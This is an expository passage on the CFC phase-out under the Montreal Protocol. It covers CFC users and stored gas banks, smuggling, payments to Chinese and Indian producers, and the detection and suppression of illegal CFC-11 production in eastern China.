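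DuPont had planned to stop even earlier, in 1994, and this worried the government. About 140 million American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs. Carmakers, who were only just starting to introduce a replacement, warned that a shortage would raise repair costs for millions of owners. Falkner recounts that the government, which had been working with the producers to speed up the phase-out, asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year. The episode shows how much a government can come to depend on a single large producer, even one whose product it is trying to eliminate.

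## CFC users and the gas stored in equipment

Canada had two CFC manufacturers in 1987 and about 2,000 companies that used the gas. *Commercial Analysis of Chlorofluorocarbon Applications in Canada* (Fontaine and Fletcher, 1988) counted both for the environment ministry, which was working out how to apply the new treaty. The two manufacturers and one large importer supplied 95 to 98 percent of the gas and employed the equivalent of 146 full-time workers. The industries that used it employed more than 20,000 people, not counting car assembly.

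| Use | Companies | CFCs used in 1987, tonnes | CFCs as a share of manufacturing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 16 | 1,900 | 20–80% |
| Rigid foam | 280 | 6,900 | 2–15% |
| Flexible foam | 18 | 1,700 | under 1% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 190 | 7,500 | under 1% in new equipment, nearly 100% in refills |
| Solvents | over 20 | 2,000 | 40–80% |
| Other | over 50 | 800 | 40–80% |

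The rows account for fewer than a third of the 2,000 companies. The producers, who knew their customers, provided the total. Most of those customers bought only small amounts.

CFC users were more concentrated in some trades than in others. Two companies made all of Canada's extruded polystyrene insulation board, while about 250 contractors mixed chemicals on site and sprayed foam onto walls, roofs and tanks. Many other foam manufacturers bought ready-mixed ingredients containing CFCs from a handful of blenders, such as BASF Canada, so a regulator who wanted to control CFCs further down the supply chain than the producers could have started with the blenders. In aerosols, the main remaining use in 1987 was cooking spray, until the company behind Pam, the market leader, stopped using CFCs.

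SBEAP, an American assistance program for small businesses, quotes EPA estimates of over 80,000 centrifugal chillers (the large cooling machines used in office buildings and hospitals), 1.6 million refrigeration units in food stores, and 540,000 in trucks and other transport.

### How a production cap reaches a repair shop

The Montreal Protocol imposed no requirements on these users. As producers' quotas shrank, the price of CFCs could rise until demand fell to what producers could still sell. Which users stopped buying first depended partly on how much of their costs went to CFCs. If the price doubled, costs would rise by 50 percent for an aerosol filler that spent half its manufacturing budget on CFCs, but by less than 1 percent for a refrigerator manufacturer.

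Sales of CFC-11 roughly followed this pattern. According to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), sales for spray cans fell from 106,627 tonnes in 1986 to 11,238 in 1991. Sales for rigid closed-cell foam, which traps gas in sealed bubbles and insulates buildings and refrigerators, rose from 129,618 tonnes to 148,034. Scarcity does not fully explain the drop in spray cans, because consumers had been pressing brands for years to stop using CFCs.

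Cost shares also fail to explain CFC use in flexible foam, the kind in cushions and mattresses. CFCs made up less than 1 percent of its manufacturing cost, yet sales of CFC-11 for open-cell foam, which includes flexible foam, fell by more than half over the same five years. Flexible foam rises mainly because water reacts with another ingredient to produce carbon dioxide, and CFC-11 only supplements it. The available substitutes evidently mattered at least as much as the price.

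People who already owned equipment had the least choice. A car air conditioner built for CFC-12 needed more CFC-12 when it leaked, unless the owner paid to convert it or did without. Lieberman, a free-market critic of the phase-out, forecast in *The High Cost of Cool* (1994) that it would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years, including $28 billion to $42 billion for vehicles. The vehicle figure comes to $200 to $300 over the decade for each of the country's 140 million cars with CFC air conditioners, and few owners would organize a campaign over that amount.

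### Gas made but not yet released

The Chemical Manufacturers Association survey for 1981 shows how much gas a production cap would have left untouched. At the end of 1980 the world held a bank of 662.4 million kilograms of CFC-11. During 1981 factories made 310.1 million more, and spray cans, foam and machines released 264.3 million:

662.4 + 310.1 − 264.3 = 708.2

The survey's figure is 712.9 million kilograms. The missing 4.7 million is 1.5 percent of the year's production, and the percentage is the same for all years since 1931 combined. The compilers probably counted gas lost at the factory as released but not as produced. For CFC-12, the allowance for this loss is 2.5 percent, and the bank was 848.7 million kilograms.

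The two banks together held 1,562 million kilograms, about twice the 759 million kilograms of both gases produced worldwide in 1981. If every CFC plant had closed at the start of 1982, that much gas would still have been left to escape.

How quickly the gas escapes depends on the product. In the industry's model, spray cans release half their gas in the year of manufacture and the rest the next year. Refrigeration equipment that mechanics open and refill, such as car air conditioners, loses its gas after about four and a half years, and a sealed household refrigerator after ten. Closed-cell foam releases its gas much more slowly. From 1994, the model used a loss of 3.66 percent of the remaining gas a year, which leaves half still in the foam after 18 years.

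The campaign against spray cans reduced CFC use and left a larger share of it in products that store the gas. According to Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*, aerosols accounted for 66 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the richer countries of the OECD in 1974. By 1981 they made up 35 percent of the reporting companies' sales. Refrigeration and closed-cell foam, which hold gas for years, rose from 28 percent of sales in 1976 to 49 percent in 1981. Emissions fell faster than production for a while, partly because more of the gas was being stored in equipment and foam.

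Later tables for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the same UNFCCC collection follow the reporting companies' gas to the end of the century:

| Thousand tonnes | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bank | 1,165 (1992) | 896 (1989) |
| Main place it was held | Closed-cell foam, 92% | Refillable refrigeration, 85% |
| Bank in 2000 | 913 | 149 |
| Production in 2000 | 10 | 25 |
| Releases in 2000 | 45 | 66 |

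The bank of CFC-12, the gas still stored in products and equipment, shrank by 83 percent in eleven years, mostly because old machines leaked or were scrapped. The CFC-11 bank, which is held in foam, shrank by only 22 percent in eight years. By 2000, foam and equipment were releasing more than four times as much CFC-11 as companies were producing. These figures are modeled and exclude producers that did not report.

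Some owners kept their machines running long after the CFC factories closed. The United States had about 80,000 large CFC chillers in 1995, and nearly half of them, just under 39,000, remained at the end of 2002, according to ACHR News' *Chiller Conversions Lag in North America*. These had not been replaced even though EPA advised that a new chiller could pay for itself in five years through lower electricity and maintenance bills.

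### Smuggled refrigerant

Those machines needed refills, and between 1996 and 2010 Article 5 parties could still make CFCs legally. A US tax widened the price gap between the United States and those countries. Congress had set it at $5.35 a pound for 1995, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12. Someone who brought in a container of a thousand cylinders without declaring them saved about $160,000 in tax, and also gained from the higher price that scarcity had created.

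Smugglers could pass off new CFC-12 as used or recycled gas, which the treaty leaves out of its production and consumption totals, because well-cleaned old CFC-12 is chemically the same as new. They could also declare a cargo as in transit to another country and then sell it locally. Miami became a main point of entry in the mid-1990s, and American prosecutors won prison sentences against some of the importers. Western Europe, where production had ended a year ahead of the treaty's deadline, also received illegal shipments, including gas from Russia and China.

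Seizures include only what customs officers found, so the true size of the trade is too uncertain to test the theory well. The trade's place in the supply chain does fit the theory, because the big American and European producers had little to gain from smuggling a product they were abandoning, whereas any garage could save money by buying an unmarked cylinder. The United States tried to extend control downstream by letting only certified technicians buy refrigerant and by banning its release during repairs and disposal. Enforcing these rules meant checking on thousands of workshops. Similar smuggling later occurred with HFCs.

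### How much is left

Banks are hard to measure because they are calculated by subtracting total emissions from total production, and both numbers are so large that a small error in either can change the result substantially. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts* that if the world had made just 5 percent more CFC-11 than it reported, the bank in 2011 would have been about 50 percent larger.

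The assumed lifetime of the gas in the atmosphere matters even more. Scientists infer emissions from the amount in the air and the rate at which it breaks down. If CFC-11 lasts longer, smaller emissions would produce the same measured amount, so more of the gas must still be in storage. The CFC-11 bank would have been empty by 2010 if the lifetime were 45 years, but would have held close to a million tonnes if it averaged about 63 years.

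Lickley and colleagues combined this top-down reasoning with a bottom-up model of the equipment. In the model, each year's bank and emissions are

Bankₜ = (1 − DEₜ) × Prodₜ + (1 − RFₜ) × Bankₜ₋₁

Emissionsₜ = DEₜ × Prodₜ + RFₜ × Bankₜ₋₁

Prod is production, DE is the share of new gas that escapes at once, and RF is the share of the old bank that leaks in a year. The researchers began with a range of plausible values for each, based on inventories of refrigerators, foam and other products. They then used a Bayesian method, which gives more weight to the combinations that best reproduce the emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements. This produced a range of likely bank sizes.

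The estimated CFC-11 and CFC-12 banks are larger than recent international assessments had assumed, and one of those assessments had treated the CFC-12 bank as already empty. If nobody recovers the gas, it will add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2100 and delay the recovery of the ozone hole by about six years. The emissions table implies that about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 remained to be emitted after 2020. Destroying all the banks in 2000 would have avoided a further 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Both scenarios give upper limits on the benefit, since nobody could recover all the gas, and foam in walls keeps saving energy while it leaks.

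The modeling suggests that the world made 13 percent more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than earlier assessments had assumed, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The reporting companies had estimated their combined error at 1.2 percent. The two figures cover different years and producers, and the extra gas could have come from countries outside the survey. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to assume that a total is accurate just because only a few companies report.

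In 2020 the researchers found that banks could account for the CFC-12 in the air, and for the CFC-11 until 2012. They then estimated CFC lifetimes and banks together in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022), this analysis found that banks could not explain emissions of 23,200 tonnes of CFC-11 and 18,300 tonnes of CFC-12 a year in 2014–2016. Illegal manufacture explains at least some of the CFC-11. The CFC-12 emissions had seemed to come from banks until the lifetime estimate was revised, which shows how well a large bank can hide new production.

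Lickley (2022) extended the model to other gases so that investigators could better distinguish between legal leaks from old equipment and new, possibly illegal production. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), from the Montreal Protocol's technical advisers, provides an independent check on the approach. It describes a model of HCFC-141b, a foam-blowing gas that replaced CFC-11, based on leak tests and product lifetimes and not fitted to atmospheric measurements. The model's estimates of historical banks agree well with Lickley's. Its emissions estimates match atmospheric measurements fairly well until 2017 and then drift away from them, which could mean either unreported production or a fault in the model.

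China's stock, by contrast, is mostly HCFCs and HFCs. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024*, covered 30 gases in 23 branches of industry and estimated the country's bank at 2.7 million tonnes in 2024, plus or minus 0.3 million. CFC-11 accounts for only about 11,000 tonnes, less than 1 percent of the amount that Lickley's figures imply had yet to escape worldwide. That estimate may be too low. Lickley and colleagues estimated that unreported production had added some 140,000 tonnes to the world's CFC-11 bank, and an inventory based on legal consumption would miss any of it that went into Chinese foam. China's CFC-12 emissions have fallen, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, interpret as evidence that the phase-out worked.

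Each generation of CFC replacements has accumulated in equipment, as CFCs did. China's bank has the same climate effect as 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nearly half of that comes from sulfur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment and which the Montreal Protocol does not cover. Gas that China exported adds the equivalent of another 11 billion tonnes in other countries, though Bai and colleagues are less sure of this figure because they do not know what the buyers used the gas for.

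### Collecting the old gas

Destroying CFCs is technically straightforward. A Canadian plant design that uses an electric arc and steam broke down more than 99.99 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 fed into it. In 2026, TEAP recommended that governments approve the design. It is harder to get the gas out of millions of products and to such a plant.

Japan has gone further than most countries, with a recycling law that requires companies to collect and destroy the fluorinated gases in discarded appliances. The companies process about 3 million refrigerators and freezers a year. In 2024 they recovered 164 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs from foam, 15 percent less than the year before. New Zealand has made product stewardship mandatory for synthetic refrigerants and opened a plant to destroy them. Many poorer countries and small island states have no reclamation center, no reliable way to return cylinders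 and nowhere to destroy the gas. TEAP estimates that managing refrigerants properly from installation to disposal could halve the emissions projected for 2050.

Emissions from banks look cheap to avoid per tonne, but the sums are small for an individual owner. Bai and colleagues cite an estimate that better handling of banks in China could avoid up to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2060, 93 percent of it for under $10 a tonne. A kilogram of CFC-11 warms the climate as much as about 5.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at $10 a tonne, half a kilogram of it in old foam would be worth $28. That would have to cover collecting the foam, transporting it and extracting the gas. Carbon credits can supply the money, and in December 2025 the American registry Verra extended its rules for destruction projects to HFCs.

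People recover old gas without being told to when it has a buyer. This doesn't happen with the CFC-11 in the insulation of demolished houses, but it does with halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing relative of CFCs that aircraft still rely on to protect engines and cargo holds. TEAP expects the recoverable supply of halon 1301 to run out around 2035, give or take four years. Consultants once thought that ships sent for scrap would yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but Bangladesh and India reported 22 tonnes in three years, because in many cases shipowners had already moved the valuable cylinders to other vessels or thieves had taken them.

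Scarcity had affected Canada's 2,000 user firms and America's car owners without the need for inspections, but it limited only the CFCs that producers had not yet sold. By the time production ended, most of the remaining CFCs belonged to people who had never taken part in the negotiations, and few of them had any reason to pay to have the gas destroyed.

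## CFC production in China, India and South Korea

The engineer Thomas Midgley presented CFCs to the American Chemical Society in 1930, so the chemistry was 57 years old when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It was also simple. Carbon tetrachloride reacts with hydrogen fluoride to make CFC-11, and CFC-11 reacts with more hydrogen fluoride to make CFC-12:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

CCl₃F + HF → CCl₂F₂ + HCl

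Plants typically make the two gases together. *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement* (Ferguson, Muir and Young, 1990), a survey for the UN's industrial development agency, points out that the reactions are simple enough for manufacturers to produce CFCs cheaply and at high purity. A newcomer with a small plant could therefore make CFCs, though not the substitutes, and an agreement among Western producers to stop making CFCs could not keep others from starting.

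### New producers

*Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, by Seidel, Ye and Andersen, reports that 22 countries made CFCs in 1986, nine of them developing countries. The larger plants in industrialized countries made about 95 percent of the total. Ferguson and colleagues put world use that year at 1.14 million tonnes. If production was about the same, all the other plants made around 57,000 tonnes.

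Developing countries then expanded production while richer countries cut it, partly because the treaty gave Article 5 parties a grace period. The World Bank (2014) reports that China's use of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. By then China produced 95,800 tonnes a year and used 87,600, more than any other country. Those totals include halons and carbon tetrachloride. CFC production alone was about 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announcement that the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau republished.

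Seidel and colleagues attribute the expansion of China's CFC production to cheap raw materials, low energy prices and strong chemical expertise. China imported 40 percent of the CFCs it used in 1991 but only 5 percent in 1997. By then it was also selling CFCs to Southeast Asia, where demand for Chinese CFCs grew as Western plants closed.

India was the second-largest CFC producer by the late 1990s, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. Its four manufacturers made about 18,000 tonnes a year around 2000. South Korea produced less than India but was still making CFCs in 2007. Their combined output that year was about 15,000 tonnes, according to the copy of UNEP's announcement at Global Policy Forum.

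The companies in the American trade association's survey made an estimated 84 percent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981. In 2000 they made 35,000 tonnes of the two gases, well below China's CFC output in 1998. A few countries still made most of the remaining CFCs, but these were not the countries that had dominated the Montreal talks.

### What China and India wanted

China and India had a small share of the world's CFC production in 1987, but they could have undone the treaty by expanding production. The original Protocol let a developing country postpone its controls for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the two countries had 37 percent of the world's population, which was about two billion people. If both had reached the limit, they would have used almost 600,000 tonnes a year, more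 than half of what the world used in 1986. The limit did not apply to them while they stayed outside the treaty, so they could have used even more.

They therefore had far more bargaining power than their share of 1986 production would suggest. McDonald thought in 1989 that both were waiting to see how much help they would get. At the parties' London meeting in June 1990, Finland's environment minister said that a major task was to make money and technology available to developing countries (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990).

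Besides money, India wanted the treaty to compel private companies in the West to share their technology for CFC substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that industrialized countries regarded this demand as "environmental blackmail", according to an opinion article in The Hindu. India failed to get a mandatory clause after China softened its position.

The London meeting instead created the Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning expenses a country would not have had without the treaty. These could include converting or closing plants, building factories for substitutes, and paying for patents and royalties. China announced in London that it would join the treaty. A day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to do the same. China ratified the treaty in June 1991.

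China and India had agreed to a principle without knowing how much money would follow. India expected about $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995, according to *The phase continues* (Sharma 1995). Pledges to the fund for all developing countries had reached only $2.7 billion by 2010. India's CFC makers also faced a proposal, backed by the industrialized countries, to ban CFC exports to other developing countries. China did better, with $623 million approved by the fund by 2005, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

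### Trade bans and South Korea

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in January 1993. DuPont and CFC producers in the European Community, Australia and Japan promised not to sell production technology to non-members. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that non-members would have to buy CFCs from one another or make their own, if they already knew how.

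A country that made its own CFCs could withstand a ban on trade in the chemicals, but the treaty also covered finished goods. By January 1992 members were to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and a year later they were to stop importing them from non-members. By 1994 they were to decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them. McDonald gives televisions, video recorders and computers as examples.

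The trade rules were a serious threat to South Korea, which exported cars, appliances and electronics. Its CFC plants could have kept supplying its factories, but from about 1993 those factories might have lost customers in every country that had joined the Protocol. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, South Korea joined the Protocol on February 27, 1992, and accepted the London Amendment on December 10, three weeks before the export ban took effect. The timing suggests that the trade rules influenced the decision, but South Korea may also have wanted reliable supplies of the substitutes that Western companies were starting to sell.

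Trade pressure probably had less effect on China and India, which could sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people at home. The number of CFC producers does not explain this difference, since two countries with similar CFC plants could respond differently if one depended more on exports.

The trade rules also applied to South Korea after it joined. Its own report revealed that it had exported relatively small amounts of HCFCs, 37 tonnes in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009, to a country that had not accepted the amendment covering those gases. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16*, the parties ruled that this put South Korea in breach of the treaty, but noted that it had taken steps to prevent such exports from 2010.

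### Paying the plants to close

In 1999 the Multilateral Fund approved $150 million to end CFC production in China, and the next year it approved $82 million for India. Those two deals made up 84 percent of the $275 million it spent on closing CFC production in five developing countries.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1999 | 2000 |
| Payment | $150 million | $82 million |
| Annual CFC output before the deal | 55,000 tonnes (1998) | 18,000 tonnes (about 2000) |
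| Payment per kilogram of annual output | $2.70 | $4.60 |
| Deadline for ending production | 2010 | 2010 |

The fund based its payments on the revenue owners would lose by closing early. Its officials looked at how much of a plant's capacity was in use, whether the plant could switch to other chemicals, and how much of it belonged to companies from richer countries. India received more per kilogram but did not necessarily get a better deal, because the output figures come from different years and the plants may have differed in age and profitability. CFCs had sold for about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s, so India's payment equaled about three years of sales at that price.

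Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* called the money a windfall for India's CFC makers. The four companies were to share $80 million of the $82 million as they gradually cut CFC production to zero. They already made HCFCs, whose final phase-out deadline was still decades away, and were considering expanding that business. To avoid paying twice, the fund wrote into the agreement that it would not help them close any CFC plants they converted to HCFCs. This was clearly the kind of compensation that Oye and Maxwell recommend. With only four companies to pay, India did not have to decide which of thousands of claimants deserved a share.

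China could spend its grant more freely. It put $17 million toward a company's plant in Xi'an that could make 5,000 tonnes a year of HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12, using the company's own patents. Indian producers tried to license HFC technology from a multinational. According to Seidel and colleagues, the producers could pay an extremely high fee, become minority partners in a joint venture, or accept limits on exports, and they rejected all three options. India had tried to prevent this problem in 1990 by demanding mandatory technology transfer.

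The World Bank, which managed China's program, had already learned that it could not phase out CFCs one company at a time. Its grants to individual firms had taken a lot of time and money and did not control the national total, because one company could expand while another closed. From 1997 the Bank and the Chinese government worked with whole industries. Each year companies submitted bids stating how much they would phase out and at what price. Those asking the least per kilogram won contracts, so their plants normally closed first.

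The Bank released money only as China met its targets, and inspectors certified that companies had dismantled old equipment. China's environmental regulator also issued quotas to the remaining producers. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that the regulator usually bans new capacity for a controlled gas a couple of years before the treaty freezes production. Without such a ban, the fund could have paid one owner to leave the business while another built a new plant.

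On July 1, 2007, China banned CFC production, two and a half years ahead of the treaty's deadline. The ban exempted CFCs used as raw materials for other chemicals or in medical aerosols, and companies had until August 15 to demolish their equipment, according to Reuters' *China moves to outlaw CFCs* (2007). The World Bank says China closed its last six plants, but UNEP announced that five of the six had closed, with about 550 tonnes of production remaining, presumably for an exempted use. By either count, China had cut its output by at least 99 percent from the 1998 level.

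Four countries still reported producing 188,000 tonnes of CFCs in 2020, more than three times China's output in 1998, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. Producers turned almost all of it into other chemicals, a use that the treaty leaves out of its production totals. Inspectors at these plants therefore have to check where the gas goes as well as how much is made.

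### CFC-11 declines too slowly

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international network called AGAGE monitor CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Air far from factories is well mixed, so a few stations can track the global average. The concentration of CFC-11 declines as the gas breaks down, and declines faster when emissions are lower.

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 declined by 0.8 percent a year. Emissions should have kept falling after that, because legal production had ended and the bank was shrinking. But from 2014 to 2018 the concentration fell by only about 0.5 percent a year, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a review by the treaty's scientific panel. The air held a little over 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points suggests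 that roughly 15,000 tonnes a year was entering it unexpectedly.

Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported the problem in *Nature* in May 2018. They estimated that emissions averaged 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year more than in 2002–2012. They also estimated that the gas's decline had slowed by about half, somewhat more than the panel's rounded figures imply.

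A change in emissions or in the winds that carry CFC-11 to the stratosphere could have altered how quickly its concentration near the ground declined. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened. Most CFC-11 comes from the north, and air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so new northern emissions build up there first. The Montzka study concluded that the extra gas probably came from new production, most likely in East Asia.

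The main alternative explanation was that old foam was leaking CFCs faster. Chipperfield and colleagues considered two estimates of the existing bank of CFCs, one of up to 1.475 million tonnes in 2018 and another of 0.9 million to 2.3 million tonnes. Despite this uncertainty, they judged faster leaks an unlikely explanation.

Emissions of two other gases from eastern China were also consistent with illegal CFC-11 production. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, and later fell. CFC-12 emissions dropped suddenly around 2016. Neither pattern is conclusive. Worldwide, year-to-year changes in carbon tetrachloride emissions did not closely follow those of CFC-11, and producers also use carbon tetrachloride to make legal chemicals.

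### Undercover buyers and downwind stations

The atmospheric measurements identified the region the emissions came from, but not the companies or industry responsible. EIA then investigated undercover in China, contacting suppliers online and buying chemical samples to test. It reported that 18 companies were selling or using CFC-11. Foam manufacturers were getting it in a ready-mixed liquid, known in the trade as white agent, to make rigid polyurethane insulation.

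EIA thought foam makers were using CFC-11 to save money. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings, and the next year it began phasing out HCFC-141b, which foam makers had been using legally. HCFC prices rose, and some companies secretly went back to CFC-11. EIA estimated that this released an average of 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2012 and 2017. Its estimate fell within the 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes that the Montzka study implied, although a sample of 18 companies is a weak basis for a national total.

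EIA handed out its report at a treaty meeting in July 2018. Japan's delegate said it might be hard to maintain support for the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. China's delegate called the accusations baseless and complained that they relied on uncorroborated social media material. By then Chinese officials had followed up on 19 companies that EIA had named to them. They had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one and were still investigating the other nine.

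In a 2019 regional analysis in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. When a plume of polluted air arrives, a station records a temporary rise in CFC-11, and computer models of the wind show where the air has been. By comparing many plumes, researchers can estimate how much each region emitted.

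Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei. Chipperfield and colleagues later gave the same increase with a wider uncertainty of 4,000 tonnes. They calculated that eastern China accounted for 60 percent of the global rise, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 100 percent. The rest might have come from other parts of China or from countries with no monitoring station nearby.

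### The crackdown

Before that analysis appeared, Chinese inspectors had begun a national campaign. Between August and October 2018 they visited 1,172 companies and found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them. They also found two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November China acknowledged to the other parties that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak".

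The government ran a second campaign the following summer. Over the two campaigns, inspectors with portable detectors tested products from more than 1,000 foam manufacturers and the firms that mix chemicals for them. China also set up a hotline with rewards for informants, developed official test methods and began monitoring carbon tetrachloride. In September 2019 the environment ministry clarified that making a banned gas counted as producing without a permit, and in 2024 the government substantially raised penalties.

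Emissions fell sharply while the crackdown was under way:

| | Annual fall in CFC-11 concentration | Global emissions, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 0.8% | about 54 |
| 2014–2016 | about 0.5% (2014–2018) | 67 ± 3 |
| 2018 | about 0.5% (2014–2018) | 70 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 0.7% (2018–2019) | about 52 |

Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 tonnes a year (±3,000) lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, which explains roughly 60 percent of the global decline.

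The inspectors can't have removed that much gas directly, because the 29.9 tonnes from the first campaign is less than half a percent of the extra amount eastern China was emitting each year. Yang notes that all three illegal plants found over the two campaigns were small and hidden, and takes this as a sign that Chinese industry had not returned to CFC production on a wide scale. But the emissions measured from the air require thousands of tonnes of production a year, probably more than was emitted, because rigid foam retains much of its gas. Either the three plants had made far more than inspectors found there, or other plants closed before inspectors reached them.

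Some producers may have stopped because they expected an inspection. Foam makers may have decided that the savings from cheap CFC-11 no longer justified the risk. Given the timing, enforcement probably caused much of the fall, but the inspection records do not show how.

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode released between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of unexpected CFC-11 through 2019. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly what emissions would have been without the illegal production. The lower figure comes from extending the linear trend in emissions from 2002–2012. The higher figure comes from comparing measured emissions with the smaller leaks that the treaty's technical advisers expected from the bank. For the same reason, the panel could say only that emissions in 2019 were still between 1,000 and 50,000 tonnes above what the pre-2010 bank alone would have produced.

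The damage was limited because the high emissions lasted only a few years. The panel expects the emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. It also estimates that illegal production could have added up to 112,000 tonnes to the bank in eastern China, most likely in foam.

### Why inspectors had missed it

China's rules worked well for producers that the government knew about. According to Yang, the country had consolidated production of ozone-depleting substances into around 50 companies, which had quotas and faced frequent inspections. But the foam industry consisted mostly of small and medium-sized firms, which would have cost far more to inspect as closely. Officials didn't expect CFC-11 to return, so they lacked the equipment and procedures to look for it. Inspectors also couldn't detect CFC-11 in the white agent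 without testing the mixture.

The treaty's accounts had the same gap. In 2005 the parties presumed China to be in breach because it reported using 20.539 tonnes of some minor CFCs, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, which was 5.4 kilograms over its limit of 20.5336 tonnes. From 2013 to 2018 the accounts omitted thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year because nobody reported them.

The prediction that cheating at a concentrated stage comes to light quickly partly failed here. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first public report. The cheating came from new producers outside the official list, rather than from known producers concealing their output, as the earlier theory had assumed. Because there were few legal producers, regulators could easily check the reports they received, but they also became too confident that their list was complete.

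Air measurements could reveal the fraud because they don't depend on a list of known sources. A thousand hidden workshops would raise the gas's average global concentration as much as one large plant with the same total emissions. Tracing the gas to a region required a station downwind, and identifying the industry required buying and testing samples. If the workshops had been in much of Africa or South America, the global networks would still have detected the rise, but scientists would probably have had trouble locating its source.

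Some illegal production may have continued despite the fall in CFC-11 emissions. EIA points out that HCFC-141b emissions rose between 2017 and 2021, including in eastern China, although countries reported making less of it. Some foam companies may have switched from illegal CFC-11 back to HCFC-141b, using unreported supplies. Unexplained emissions of HFC-23 have also renewed suspicion of China.

In 2024 the Montreal Protocol's members approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations that could fill the gaps in the monitoring network.

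## How many sources greenhouse gases have

There are billions of greenhouse gas emitters if every car, boiler and cow counts as one. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles, two billion households, 600 million farms and 1.5 billion cattle. Far fewer companies produced the fuel that the cars and boilers burn, and 32 companies account for more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Methane from cattle can't be traced to a similar group of fuel producers, so the number of sources depends on the gas and on whether one counts the emitters or the companies that supply their fuel.

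### Gases and sectors

EDGAR, the European Union's emissions database, puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at a record 54.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. According to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), carbon dioxide made up 73.8 percent of that total, methane 17.6 percent, nitrous oxide 5.3 percent and fluorinated gases 3.3 percent. The total excludes emissions from land use, such as clearing forests.

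*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) breaks emissions down by sector. The table below shows the shares from its 2024 figures, again without land use. It omits the extraction of other minerals, which adds 0.4 percent.

| Sector | Share of emissions | Where the gas escapes | Narrower stage upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 26% | Power plants | Coal and gas producers |
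| Manufacturing | 17% | Steel mills, cement works, chemical plants | Fuel producers, for part of it |
| Fossil fuel operations | 16% | Mines, wells, pipelines, refineries | None needed |
| Transportation | 15% | Vehicles, ships, aircraft | Refineries and oil producers |
| Agriculture | 12% | Fields and animals | Fertilizer factories, for some nitrous oxide |
| Buildings | 7% | Boilers and stoves | Gas utilities and fuel suppliers |
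| Waste | 3% | Landfills and sewage | None |
| Fluorinated gases | 3% | Equipment and chemical plants | Gas manufacturers |

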